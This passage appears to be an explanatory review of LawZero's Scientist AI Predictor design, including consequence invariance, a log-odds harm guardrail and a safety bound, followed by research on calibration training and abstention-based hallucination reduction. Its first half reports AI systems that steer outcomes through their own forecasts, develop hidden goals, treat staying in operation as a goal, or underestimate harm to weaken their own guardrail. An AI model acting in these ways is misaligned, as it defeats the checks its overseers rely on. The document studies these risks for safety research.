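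The method therefore gives accurate answers about a world in which nobody hears the answer. To get a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works, people have to test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. If they hide one oracle's answer, they also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the system's planning model. It also notes that people who ask about future risks usually want the forecast to lead to actions that make it false. A warning that a dam will burst has served its purpose if engineers then repair the dam.

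### Consequence invariance

LawZero's consequence invariance requirement aims to prevent a prediction's effects from having any influence on training. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts the World Cup. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. He couldn't do this if he forecast only matches from past tournaments.

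The Scientist AI Predictor likewise trains on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards or penalises a Predictor for the actual or expected consequences of people using its answers. Under the same rule, developers may choose between checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) by comparing them on fixed data, but not by how well each one did after release. They can include later events as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

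The Predictor still has to account for its own influence to predict a run on the bank accurately. It therefore learns to answer questions such as "What would the chance of a run be if the newspaper published 10%?" It treats the published number as an intervention, meaning something set from outside. Normally, a published forecast of 90% would be evidence that the forecaster had seen bad news about the bank. A number set from outside is not evidence of earlier events, so it can change the Predictor's estimates only for later ones.

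A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a number that stays correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here Q is again the Predictor's probability, and "do" marks the intervention. In the bank example, q can be 10%, 60% or 90%. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among these values by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm, which is 10% here. If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can use one that comes close.

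This improves on letting a scoring rule make the choice, but it needs good answers about forecasts that nobody has published. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this as an open problem. A bank faces each crisis only once, with one set of headlines, so there is no record of what would have happened with different ones. Bengio's group suggests creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

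Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. If we swap futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, the training process should treat the swapped Predictors exactly as it treated the originals.

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves one step left or right at random, and published forecasts affect the odds. A Predictor that meets the definition can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because left and right are mirror images and nothing favours +5 over −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the prior has. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the informal rule.

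### Which training methods does this rule out?

The rule excludes preference training, because a rater's approval is an effect of the answer. It also excludes rewarding an agent for completing tasks in the world, updating a model on users' reactions, and choosing the checkpoint that keeps users talking longest. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, it also excludes objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance.

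Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions is a less obvious case. Suppose developers collect 10,000 questions that were settled last year, hide all later documents from the model, and reward each forecast with its Brier score. The forecasts can't have influenced events that were already over, so this form of reinforcement learning seems to satisfy LawZero's ban on rewarding consequences. Separate arguments would be needed to show that it meets LawZero's other requirements, such as an objective that only the Bayesian posterior minimises.

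When a model is trained on questions that are still open, whether it has a reason to mislead depends on who sees its forecasts. If the model publishes a forecast in January and gets its reward in June, it can gain by making the forecast come true. If the developers keep every forecast secret until the question is settled, readers can't react to it, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answers. Choosing the checkpoint that did best in a public forecasting tournament would break this secrecy rule, even if the tournament results were never used in training.

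Successive training runs can also form a loop because, although each run may satisfy the rule, its dataset will include events that an earlier Predictor influenced. This is the retraining that took the newspaper to 10% or 90%, depending on where it started. LawZero's Predictor has a better chance of detecting this influence, since its records can include what the earlier model published and when. Bengio and colleagues also say that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future Predictors. That would be hard to enforce, since a company would probably redesign a product its customers disliked.

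### The guardrail

Training is less likely to produce a Predictor that steers the world if it doesn't reward steering, but it might still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is unlikely, at least when a guardrail checks each answer before release.

The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as "the system has reduced people's ability to shut it down". Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer and the probability if it withholds the answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the log-odds of H are higher with release than with withholding by at least a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

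In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, and it estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 10%, releasing it raises the log-odds of harm from −2.20 to −0.85. That increase of 1.35 is above a threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail would block the answer. Using log-odds also makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. A rise in probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by 4.6, although it adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

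This comparison assumes that silence is safe, but silence could be more dangerous than answering when a hospital needs to know at once whether two drugs interact. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks, so a Predictor that underestimates harm weakens its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that always abstains. For instance, if the probability of H rises from 1% to 2%, its log-odds rise by 0.70.

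### The safety bound

The main result, Theorem 5.26, says that at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define these terms by sorting all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

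The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed that number either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once readers grant its assumptions. The formal assumption about training is only that some finite C_bad exists, together with a technical condition that training can't reach Predictors that were impossible at the start. If C_bad were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The safety case therefore depends on C_bad and R_shell both being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

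### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

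But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors had learned that flattering a distressed person is harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 wrong approvals, and about 1% of Predictors could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors coincide with ways in which Predictors of similar loss commonly differ.

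They also argue that a broad misconception would cause many errors and so put the Predictor in a different loss band. This helps only partly, because R_shell is the maximum over all bands, and a misconception that was common in any band would weaken the bound. A more detailed bound in the appendix treats each band separately, so it could still be useful if training rarely ended in bands where the misconception is common.

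R_shell would be hard to measure directly because randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so drawing more of them would give us little information about the bands where training should end. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

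### Does training favour dangerous Predictors?

The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance. If no part of the training signal depends on later harm, training can favour dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something that does affect training. For example, training might favour networks that model people well, and those networks might also be better at manipulating people. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such correlations by checking whether information available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predicts which networks fall into a stand-in for the dangerous group.

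The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. In the limit of unlimited training, the Predictor matches the posterior, so its guarded use is safe if guarded use of the posterior is safe. This result does not depend on either term of the bound, but it does not apply to a Predictor that is still some way from the limit.

The guardrail must also work over a whole deployment, and checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee that. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.05 and the increases added up, a risk of 0.1% would become about 13%, even though every answer would pass a threshold of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues list this as an extra assumption that developers must check, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

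### Goals inside the network

A network trained only for accuracy might still develop an internal process that pursues a goal of its own. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) traces misbehaviour in current agents to two stages of their training. The agents first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then trains them to choose actions for their effects. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so it can become a goal too. LawZero's design removes both sources but can't guarantee that there are no others.

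Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies regardless of how a hidden goal arose. To cause the kind of harm they consider, the network would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Training always gives some weight to questions about harm, so those errors would raise its loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

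However, the penalty could be tiny, because a network that answered honestly on almost all questions and wrongly on a few thousand unusual ones might have nearly the lowest possible loss. In that case, the reply again depends on such networks being rare. The bound also isn't meant to cover harm that could come from a single wrong answer, such as a false assurance that a new virus can't infect people.

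### Biased data and priors

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the dataset contains no hint that a chemical is poisonous, the posterior may assign harm a low probability, and the guardrail will release instructions for using the chemical. People could die, yet the Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous under the definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat the adequacy of the data as a separate question.

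Someone could also choose the data or the prior so that honest inference leads to harmful answers. The paper sets this case aside, arguing that it would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. It adds that if the posterior attributed the data to a hidden malicious agent, it would also predict the harm that agent would do, so the guardrail should become more cautious. This reply is reasonable if the Predictor has identified the agent, but it doesn't help when the data hide the danger.

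### Misuse and agents built on top

An honest Predictor could help a criminal as readily as a doctor. The safety theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will need to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts and couldn't ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in the user's position would make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter the questions. The filter would also need to consider earlier questions, because a user might split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

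Developers can also easily turn a predictor into an agent by writing a program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want the goals written in code that people can audit and the Predictor used to check each action for harm, but they leave the safety of these agents to future work. If developers then trained the Predictor on how well its agent performed, they would break consequence invariance, and the argument that C_bad is small would no longer hold.

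*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises doubts about AI oracles in general rather than about this theorem. It repeats a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its aims conflict with its users'. LawZero's answer is instead to train a system that has no such aims. The paper also argues that access to an oracle is a source of power, that someone must decide whom it serves because resources are limited, and that if people can build one oracle, they can probably build more.

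If two newspapers each use a Predictor, the right forecast for one depends on what the other publishes. Bengio and colleagues prove their bound for a single Predictor and have not yet shown whether it holds when several interact.

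## Does scoring models this way make them calibrated?

The arguments for LawZero's Predictor depend on training to bring its probabilities close to the right ones. The experiments with GRPO showed that a strictly proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee this. It also doesn't guarantee that a model calibrated on one kind of question will stay calibrated on another. Researchers have tested both points on chatbots that state their confidence after answering and on models that output only probabilities.

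### Adding a confidence score to reasoning training

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to reason in writing, give an answer, discuss how uncertain it is and then state a confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

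The training set contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two different paragraphs. Both of these paragraphs were removed for a third of the questions and one was removed for another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It was given eight paragraphs to read in every case.

They compared the RLCR-trained model with the same model trained only on correctness. They also trained a second model of the same size as a classifier to estimate whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. The table shows the better of their two classifiers on those questions.

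| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

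The correctness-trained model was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly the figures it would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The correctness-trained model's AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, and RLCR's was 0.69.

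Attaching the same confidence to every answer would achieve most of this improvement on HotpotQA. If we replaced the correctness-trained model's stated confidence with 63%, its accuracy on that dataset, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.23. RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better. Most of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore came from no longer claiming certainty, and much less came from identifying which answers were likely to be wrong. On the unfamiliar questions, the fixed 63% would score about 0.26, so RLCR's advantage there is clearer.

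A second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, was less encouraging. On mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). But the separate classifiers did equally well on calibration and slightly better on the Brier score. On five unfamiliar datasets, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.25, about half that of correctness-only training. Its Brier score there was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering "50%" to everything.

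Damani and colleagues also tried a version that was first trained on 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. This reduced the error on unfamiliar questions to 0.18, but accuracy on those questions fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect the extra step erased some of the model's earlier knowledge.

Apart from that version, RLCR did not consistently reduce accuracy. Compared with correctness-only training, its accuracy was 0.9 points lower on HotpotQA and 0.2 points lower on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, it was 2.3 points higher in one experiment and 1.6 points lower in the other. Keeping the reward for correctness seems to matter for accuracy. According to Damani and colleagues, earlier methods that rewarded only the confidence, including one by Stangel and colleagues, could reduce accuracy because a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately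 wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. The researchers tested the two separately. When they asked the correctness-trained model for the same written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

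### Giving several answers with a probability each

An RLCR model's confidences can be inconsistent with each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of the different answers. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same group next trained a model to list several possible answers together, with a confidence for each. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might answer tuberculosis with 40% confidence, pneumonia with 30% and bronchitis with 30%. The reward counts the right answers in the list and subtracts the average Brier score of the confidences. If a question has only one right answer, a further reward pushes the model to keep the sum of its confidences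 at or below 100%.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 diagnostic cases, in which several diagnoses can count as right because each fits the symptoms. Its lists of three contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average and took 510 tokens, while three samples from the single-answer RLCR model contained 0.65 and took 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On HotpotQA and programming tasks, the new method's first answer was instead right more often than the old one's, by 19% to 17% and 48% to 27%.

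Puri and colleagues report that the new method also improved calibration for whole lists: the stated chance that a list contains at least one right answer came closer to how often it did. A doctor would probably care about this number when deciding whether to order more tests.

### Calibrated randomness

Some work on "calibration" trains models to give each answer with a specified frequency, rather than to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models for random numbers. A model asked for a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, for example, should answer "4" in about 20% of attempts.

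Fine-tuning 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions reduced the typical distance between the requested distribution and the model's outputs by a factor of two to four. This was measured on 12 other families not used in training. The improvement persisted when the prompts were reworded, but some models became worse at arithmetic.

Baldelli and colleagues state that their use of "calibration" does not refer to the model's knowledge, so a model could produce perfectly random numbers and still assign 95% probability to a common misconception. Their result does show that fine-tuning with fairly little compute can give a model much finer control over its output probabilities. It does not show whether the model can determine which probabilities to aim for, because the prompts in their experiments supplied that information.

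### Models that return only probabilities

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities rather than text. A user sends it some text and questions with fixed answer options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. For one type of question, it returns the probability that a statement is true, so its format is much like that of LawZero's Predictor. Researchers call such systems typed decision models. Laya is a similar model with public weights.

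TypeSafe says it trains Jev with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but it has not published the reward, the data or the architecture. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, notes that TypeSafe also gives no results on public benchmarks. TypeSafe instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading models, which measures agreement with those models rather than truth.

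*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Jev on 37 public datasets for less than $10. The researchers sent the same questions to two open chat models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probability of each answer directly from their next-token probabilities. The table shows the calibration errors.

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
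|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options (22 datasets pooled) | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes-or-no question (8 datasets pooled) | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text (3 datasets pooled) | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over all 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Jev and Qwen are level when every dataset gets equal weight. Jev looks better on the first two types of question in the pooled figures, but three large datasets supply 63% of the answers in the first row. Jev's probabilities are useful because people can act on its high-probability answers and check the rest. For example, on a set of banking requests with 77 possible categories, its accuracy was 79.7% overall and 96.3% on the half of its answers with the highest probabilities.

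Jev did worst when a single text came with many yes-or-no questions, such as whether it expresses each of 28 emotions. It gave an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question in isolation, so its answers don't take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two of the emotions. A truth predictor that judged every statement separately could have the same problem.

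*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) also compares Jev with open models. On six public datasets kept out of training, it reports an average calibration error of 0.062 for one of its own models and 0.066 for Jev. On a slightly larger collection, every open model tested with about 30 billion parameters was at least as accurate as Jev, including models with no special training for the task.

Ordinary language models can therefore already have well-calibrated answer probabilities, as the GPT-4 plots suggested for a pretrained model. But Gemma was overconfident on the questions with several options. Its top answer had an average probability of 93.6% but was right only 72.8% of the time.

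Public benchmarks may also make Jev look better than it is. On MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, Jev did better on the calculation-heavy questions than on the others, while both chat models did worse on them. This is odd because Jev answers without written working and its developer lists arithmetic as a weakness. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the questions were in Jev's training data, but they can't confirm this without access to that data.

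### What happens when Jev reports 100%?

TypeSafe's documentation says that outcomes with probability 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", but adds that this describes groups of predictions, not any single one. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested the claim with 2,000 short requests to a digital assistant, in Portuguese and English. For each request, Jev chose the user's intention from five options. Brom used half of the requests for tuning and measured accuracy and calibration on the other half.

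Jev was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with calibration errors of 0.020 and 0.019. Of the answers it gave a probability of 1.00, 724 of 728 were right in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English. The four wrong answers in each language show that 1.00 can't mean certainty, but Jev rounds to two decimals, and the results are compatible with 1.00 meaning 99.5% or higher.

This rounding hardly matters for sorting customer requests, but it would matter a great deal for a guardrail that has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

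### What the choice of objective contributes

TypeSafe keeps its training secret, so we can't tell from tests of Jev whether a proper scoring rule caused its calibration. Experiments that change only the training objective are more informative.

Li and colleagues' method for listing people's beliefs also predicts how often people choose each answer. They compared several objectives on opinion surveys, including PRDO, from *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026). PRDO has the model write four rationales for each question, measures the probability the model gives every answer after each rationale, and adjusts the network directly to improve a proper score of those probabilities. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of answers on one survey dataset (0 is a perfect match).

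| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Reward for matching a person's answer | 0.104 | 0.182 |
| Supervised training on people's answers | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| PRDO | 0.046 | 0.036 |

Rewarding the models for matching the labels made both worse than no training, because a model gets the most reward by putting all the probability on the most popular answer. The two objectives based on proper scoring rules improved both models by similar amounts. The labels were people's opinions, so the experiment shows that these objectives can teach a model how common each opinion is, but it doesn't show that they can teach a model how likely a statement is to be true.

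*SanSi* (2026) compared using a proper score as a reward in reinforcement learning with using one as an ordinary training loss, training a typed decision model three times each way. For reinforcement learning, it subtracted the model's stated probability from the usual reward of 1 or 0, which on average pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score does. Average accuracy was nearly equal, at 71.7% with reinforcement learning and 72.0% with supervised training. Calibration error was lower with reinforcement learning in all three runs, averaging 0.076 compared with 0.093. The difference is small and comes from a single model.

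*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) argues for a simpler option when developers already know the right answers, which is to apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities. This has the same optimum as the reward and avoids the random noise from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is still useful for models that reason in writing, because their developers usually don't have a correct chain of reasoning to train on.

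Proper scoring rules can also score predictions against events instead of labels. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a typed decision model trained partly on actions in an environment with an element of chance. The model gives a probability to each option and gets a Brier reward that depends on which option the environment rewarded, so nobody has to write down the right answer for this part of the training.

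### Calibration on new subjects and in new languages

The RLCR results show that calibration can carry over to new subjects, but only partly. Even in the better experiment, calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often still high.

Jev did much better when only the language changed. Brom tested it on the same assistant requests in 51 other languages and regional variants. Its accuracy was up to 9.4 points lower than in English, but its calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030, so its confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy.

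However, good calibration didn't make a fixed confidence threshold reliable across languages. Brom used English requests to choose a threshold above which at least 95% of Jev's answers should be right. Accuracy above that threshold reached 95% in only 8 of the 51 other languages and variants. In English, Jev was accurate enough that the threshold accepted more than 99% of its answers. If both its accuracy and its average confidence dropped to 92% in another language, its calibration would be intact, but a threshold that accepted nearly every answer would give about 92% accuracy.

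Ordinary typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but in 9 of 12 noisy conditions Jev no longer reliably met the 95% target. A company that wants to use such thresholds would need to choose them on data that resembles its real traffic, including the spelling mistakes.

The language test used easy questions with five options, and Jev was less well calibrated on harder tasks. Across the 22 datasets with a choice between options, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was overconfident on 20, and that its calibration error was usually largest where its accuracy was lowest. On a test of logical inference in 18 languages, 16 of them African, Jev was right 64.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.165.

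Calibration also doesn't give a model information it lacks. Brom asked Jev and Laya to predict whether the next monthly value in a time series would rise or fall, and neither did better than always giving the same answer. Like Anna, a model that can't predict the direction can still be calibrated by reporting the base rate.

### Does the number reflect what the model knows?

A model could learn to state sensible confidences just by detecting which questions are hard. In the HotpotQA experiment, it could lower its confidence when an important paragraph was missing. That is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't require access to anything the model represents internally about the answer.

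There is some evidence that the correctness-trained model already had information about which of its answers were right. Damani and colleagues also measured confidence by averaging the token probabilities of that model's answers. These averages were far too high, but on HotpotQA they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.69. On unfamiliar questions, their AUROC fell to 0.60 while RLCR's stayed at 0.68, so the RLCR model must have learned more than to report these token probabilities.

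The RLCR model also usually gave similar confidences when it analysed the same answer several times. These could have come from a stable internal estimate of whether the answer was right, or from how difficult the question seemed. The confidence totals above 100% on unfamiliar questions suggest that, at least on those questions, the model wasn't weighing each answer properly against its alternatives.

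Typed decision models give more reason for caution. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which swapping the labels "yes" and "no" between the criteria changed about half of Jev's answers. Jev should have switched its answer whenever the labels were swapped, since the question was the same in substance. Its probabilities therefore depend on the labels as well as the facts.

Brom found a similar weakness in a version of Laya that he had fine-tuned on assistant requests. By searching for the most damaging typo in a single word, he could change 27.5% of the model's decisions on 200 Portuguese requests. Half of the decisions that changed originally had a probability of 0.9999 or more. In an English example, the model correctly classified "open temperature" as a question about the weather with 99.93% confidence, but when he changed the request to "open temprature", its top choice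 was to play music.

The fine-tuned models had also learned which requests are common. When Brom made the five options harder to tell apart and then removed the request, two fine-tuned versions still picked the right intention 44% and 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. On these harder questions, their whole advantage over Jev came from cases they could get right without reading the request.

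Good forecasters use base rates, and doing so helps calibration as long as the rates stay the same. But if the mix of questions changes, a model that relies on the old rates will be confidently wrong. The developers of this-that-model-1.0 guard against one such shortcut by adding a "none of the above" option to some training questions and varying whether it is the right answer, so that the model can't infer the answer from the option's presence.

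All of these tests look only at inputs and outputs, so they can't settle whether a well-behaved confidence reports an internal belief.

### The cheap alternative

Developers can also adjust the probabilities after training. The standard method, temperature scaling, uses a single number T. With two options, it divides the log-odds of each probability by T, so a T above 1 makes the model less confident and a T below 1 makes it more confident. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of labeled examples.

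Brom fitted T on 1,000 requests for each version of Laya. One version was overconfident in Portuguese. Its fitted T was 1.77, which turns a probability of 90% into 78%, and its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.045. Another version was badly underconfident in English. Its fitted T was 0.40, which turns 70% into 89%, and its calibration error fell from 0.232 to 0.022, about as low as Jev's.

In the second result, training with a proper scoring rule was not enough to make the model calibrated. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes Laya's released training recipe, which combines a reward built from proper scoring rules with an ordinary supervised loss. The model was still far from calibrated on new data, and fitting one number after training removed most of the error.

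Tang and Zheng describe a comparison that supports the same conclusion. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model to write its answers and another to return probabilities directly. After temperature scaling, both had a calibration error of 0.050. The second copy was somewhat better at ranking cases, with an AUROC of 0.972 versus 0.950.

Rescaling has limits that better training might overcome. With two options, it can't change which cases the model is more confident about, so it can't help a model whose confidence is uninformative. The correctness-trained model in the HotpotQA experiment gave near-certain confidence for every answer, and rescaling could only lower it to the same number for all of them. The token probabilities would be a better starting point because they contained information about which answers were right. In the main comparison, Damani and colleagues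 used these probabilities without rescaling, and the calibration error was 0.36.

Scaling with a single T can also leave large errors in particular groups, even when the overall error is small. After scaling, the overconfident version of Laya had an overall error of 0.045 in Portuguese, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Part of that difference arises because the measure exaggerates errors in small groups, though Brom doesn't think this explains all of it. The method also needs the original, unrounded probabilities. About three quarters of Jev's answers in Brom's test had a probability that was rounded to 1.00, and no choice of T can change those.

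## Does it reduce hallucination?

A model can hallucinate less in three ways. It can store more knowledge, so that more of its answers are true. It can withhold the answers most likely to be false. Or it can give those answers but label them as doubtful, so that they count as guesses rather than hallucinations.

Suppose we ask a model 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 400 questions, a 60% chance on each of 300, and a 10% chance on each of the other 300, and it can identify which group each question belongs to.

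| Rule | Right answers | False answers | Abstentions | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 590 | 410 | 0 | 59% |
| Answer if above 50% sure | 560 | 140 | 300 | 80% |
| Answer if above 90% sure | 380 | 20 | 600 | 95% |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Abstaining below 50% removes 270 false answers and only 30 right ones, which most users would accept. Raising the threshold to 90% removes another 120 false answers but also another 180 right ones, which might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. A developer who went from the top row to the bottom row could announce a 95% cut in false answers, although the model had learned nothing and gave 210 fewer right answers.

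If the model instead answers everything and states its confidence, all 410 false answers remain, but it gives 270 of them a 10% chance of being true and only 20 a 95% chance. If the model learned enough to be right on 90% of the middle group, it could answer everything and give 680 right answers and 320 false ones. We can't distinguish these cases by hallucination rate alone, so we also need the number of right answers and abstentions.

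### Rewarding "I don't know"

A reward based only on correctness gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns an average of 2q − 1 points, so it scores better than "I don't know" only when q is above 50%.

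They trained two small models on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They ran every test with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer. For comparison, they trained the same models the same way, except that "I don't know" also scored −1. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with abstentions calculated by subtraction.

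| Documents | Training | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | "I don't know" costs 1 point | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | "I don't know" costs 1 point | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the TruthRL model did better than the untrained model only because it abstained more, and its share of right answers fell slightly. With documents, the share of right answers rose by almost 7 points, probably because the model learned to use the documents better, but false answers still fell mostly because it abstained more.

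With documents, TruthRL's abstentions removed 28.9 points of false answers and 7.8 points of right ones, compared with the other trained model. Abstaining equally often but at random would have removed only about 18 points of false answers and about 19 points of right ones. The model had therefore learned something about which of its answers to hold back.

Changing the reward for "I don't know" moved the model along the same kind of trade-off as in the 1,000-question example. These are the results on CRAG with documents.

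| Points for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from −0.5 to 0 reduced false answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Going from 0 to 0.5 removed only a further 3.6 points of false answers, along with 6.1 points of right ones.

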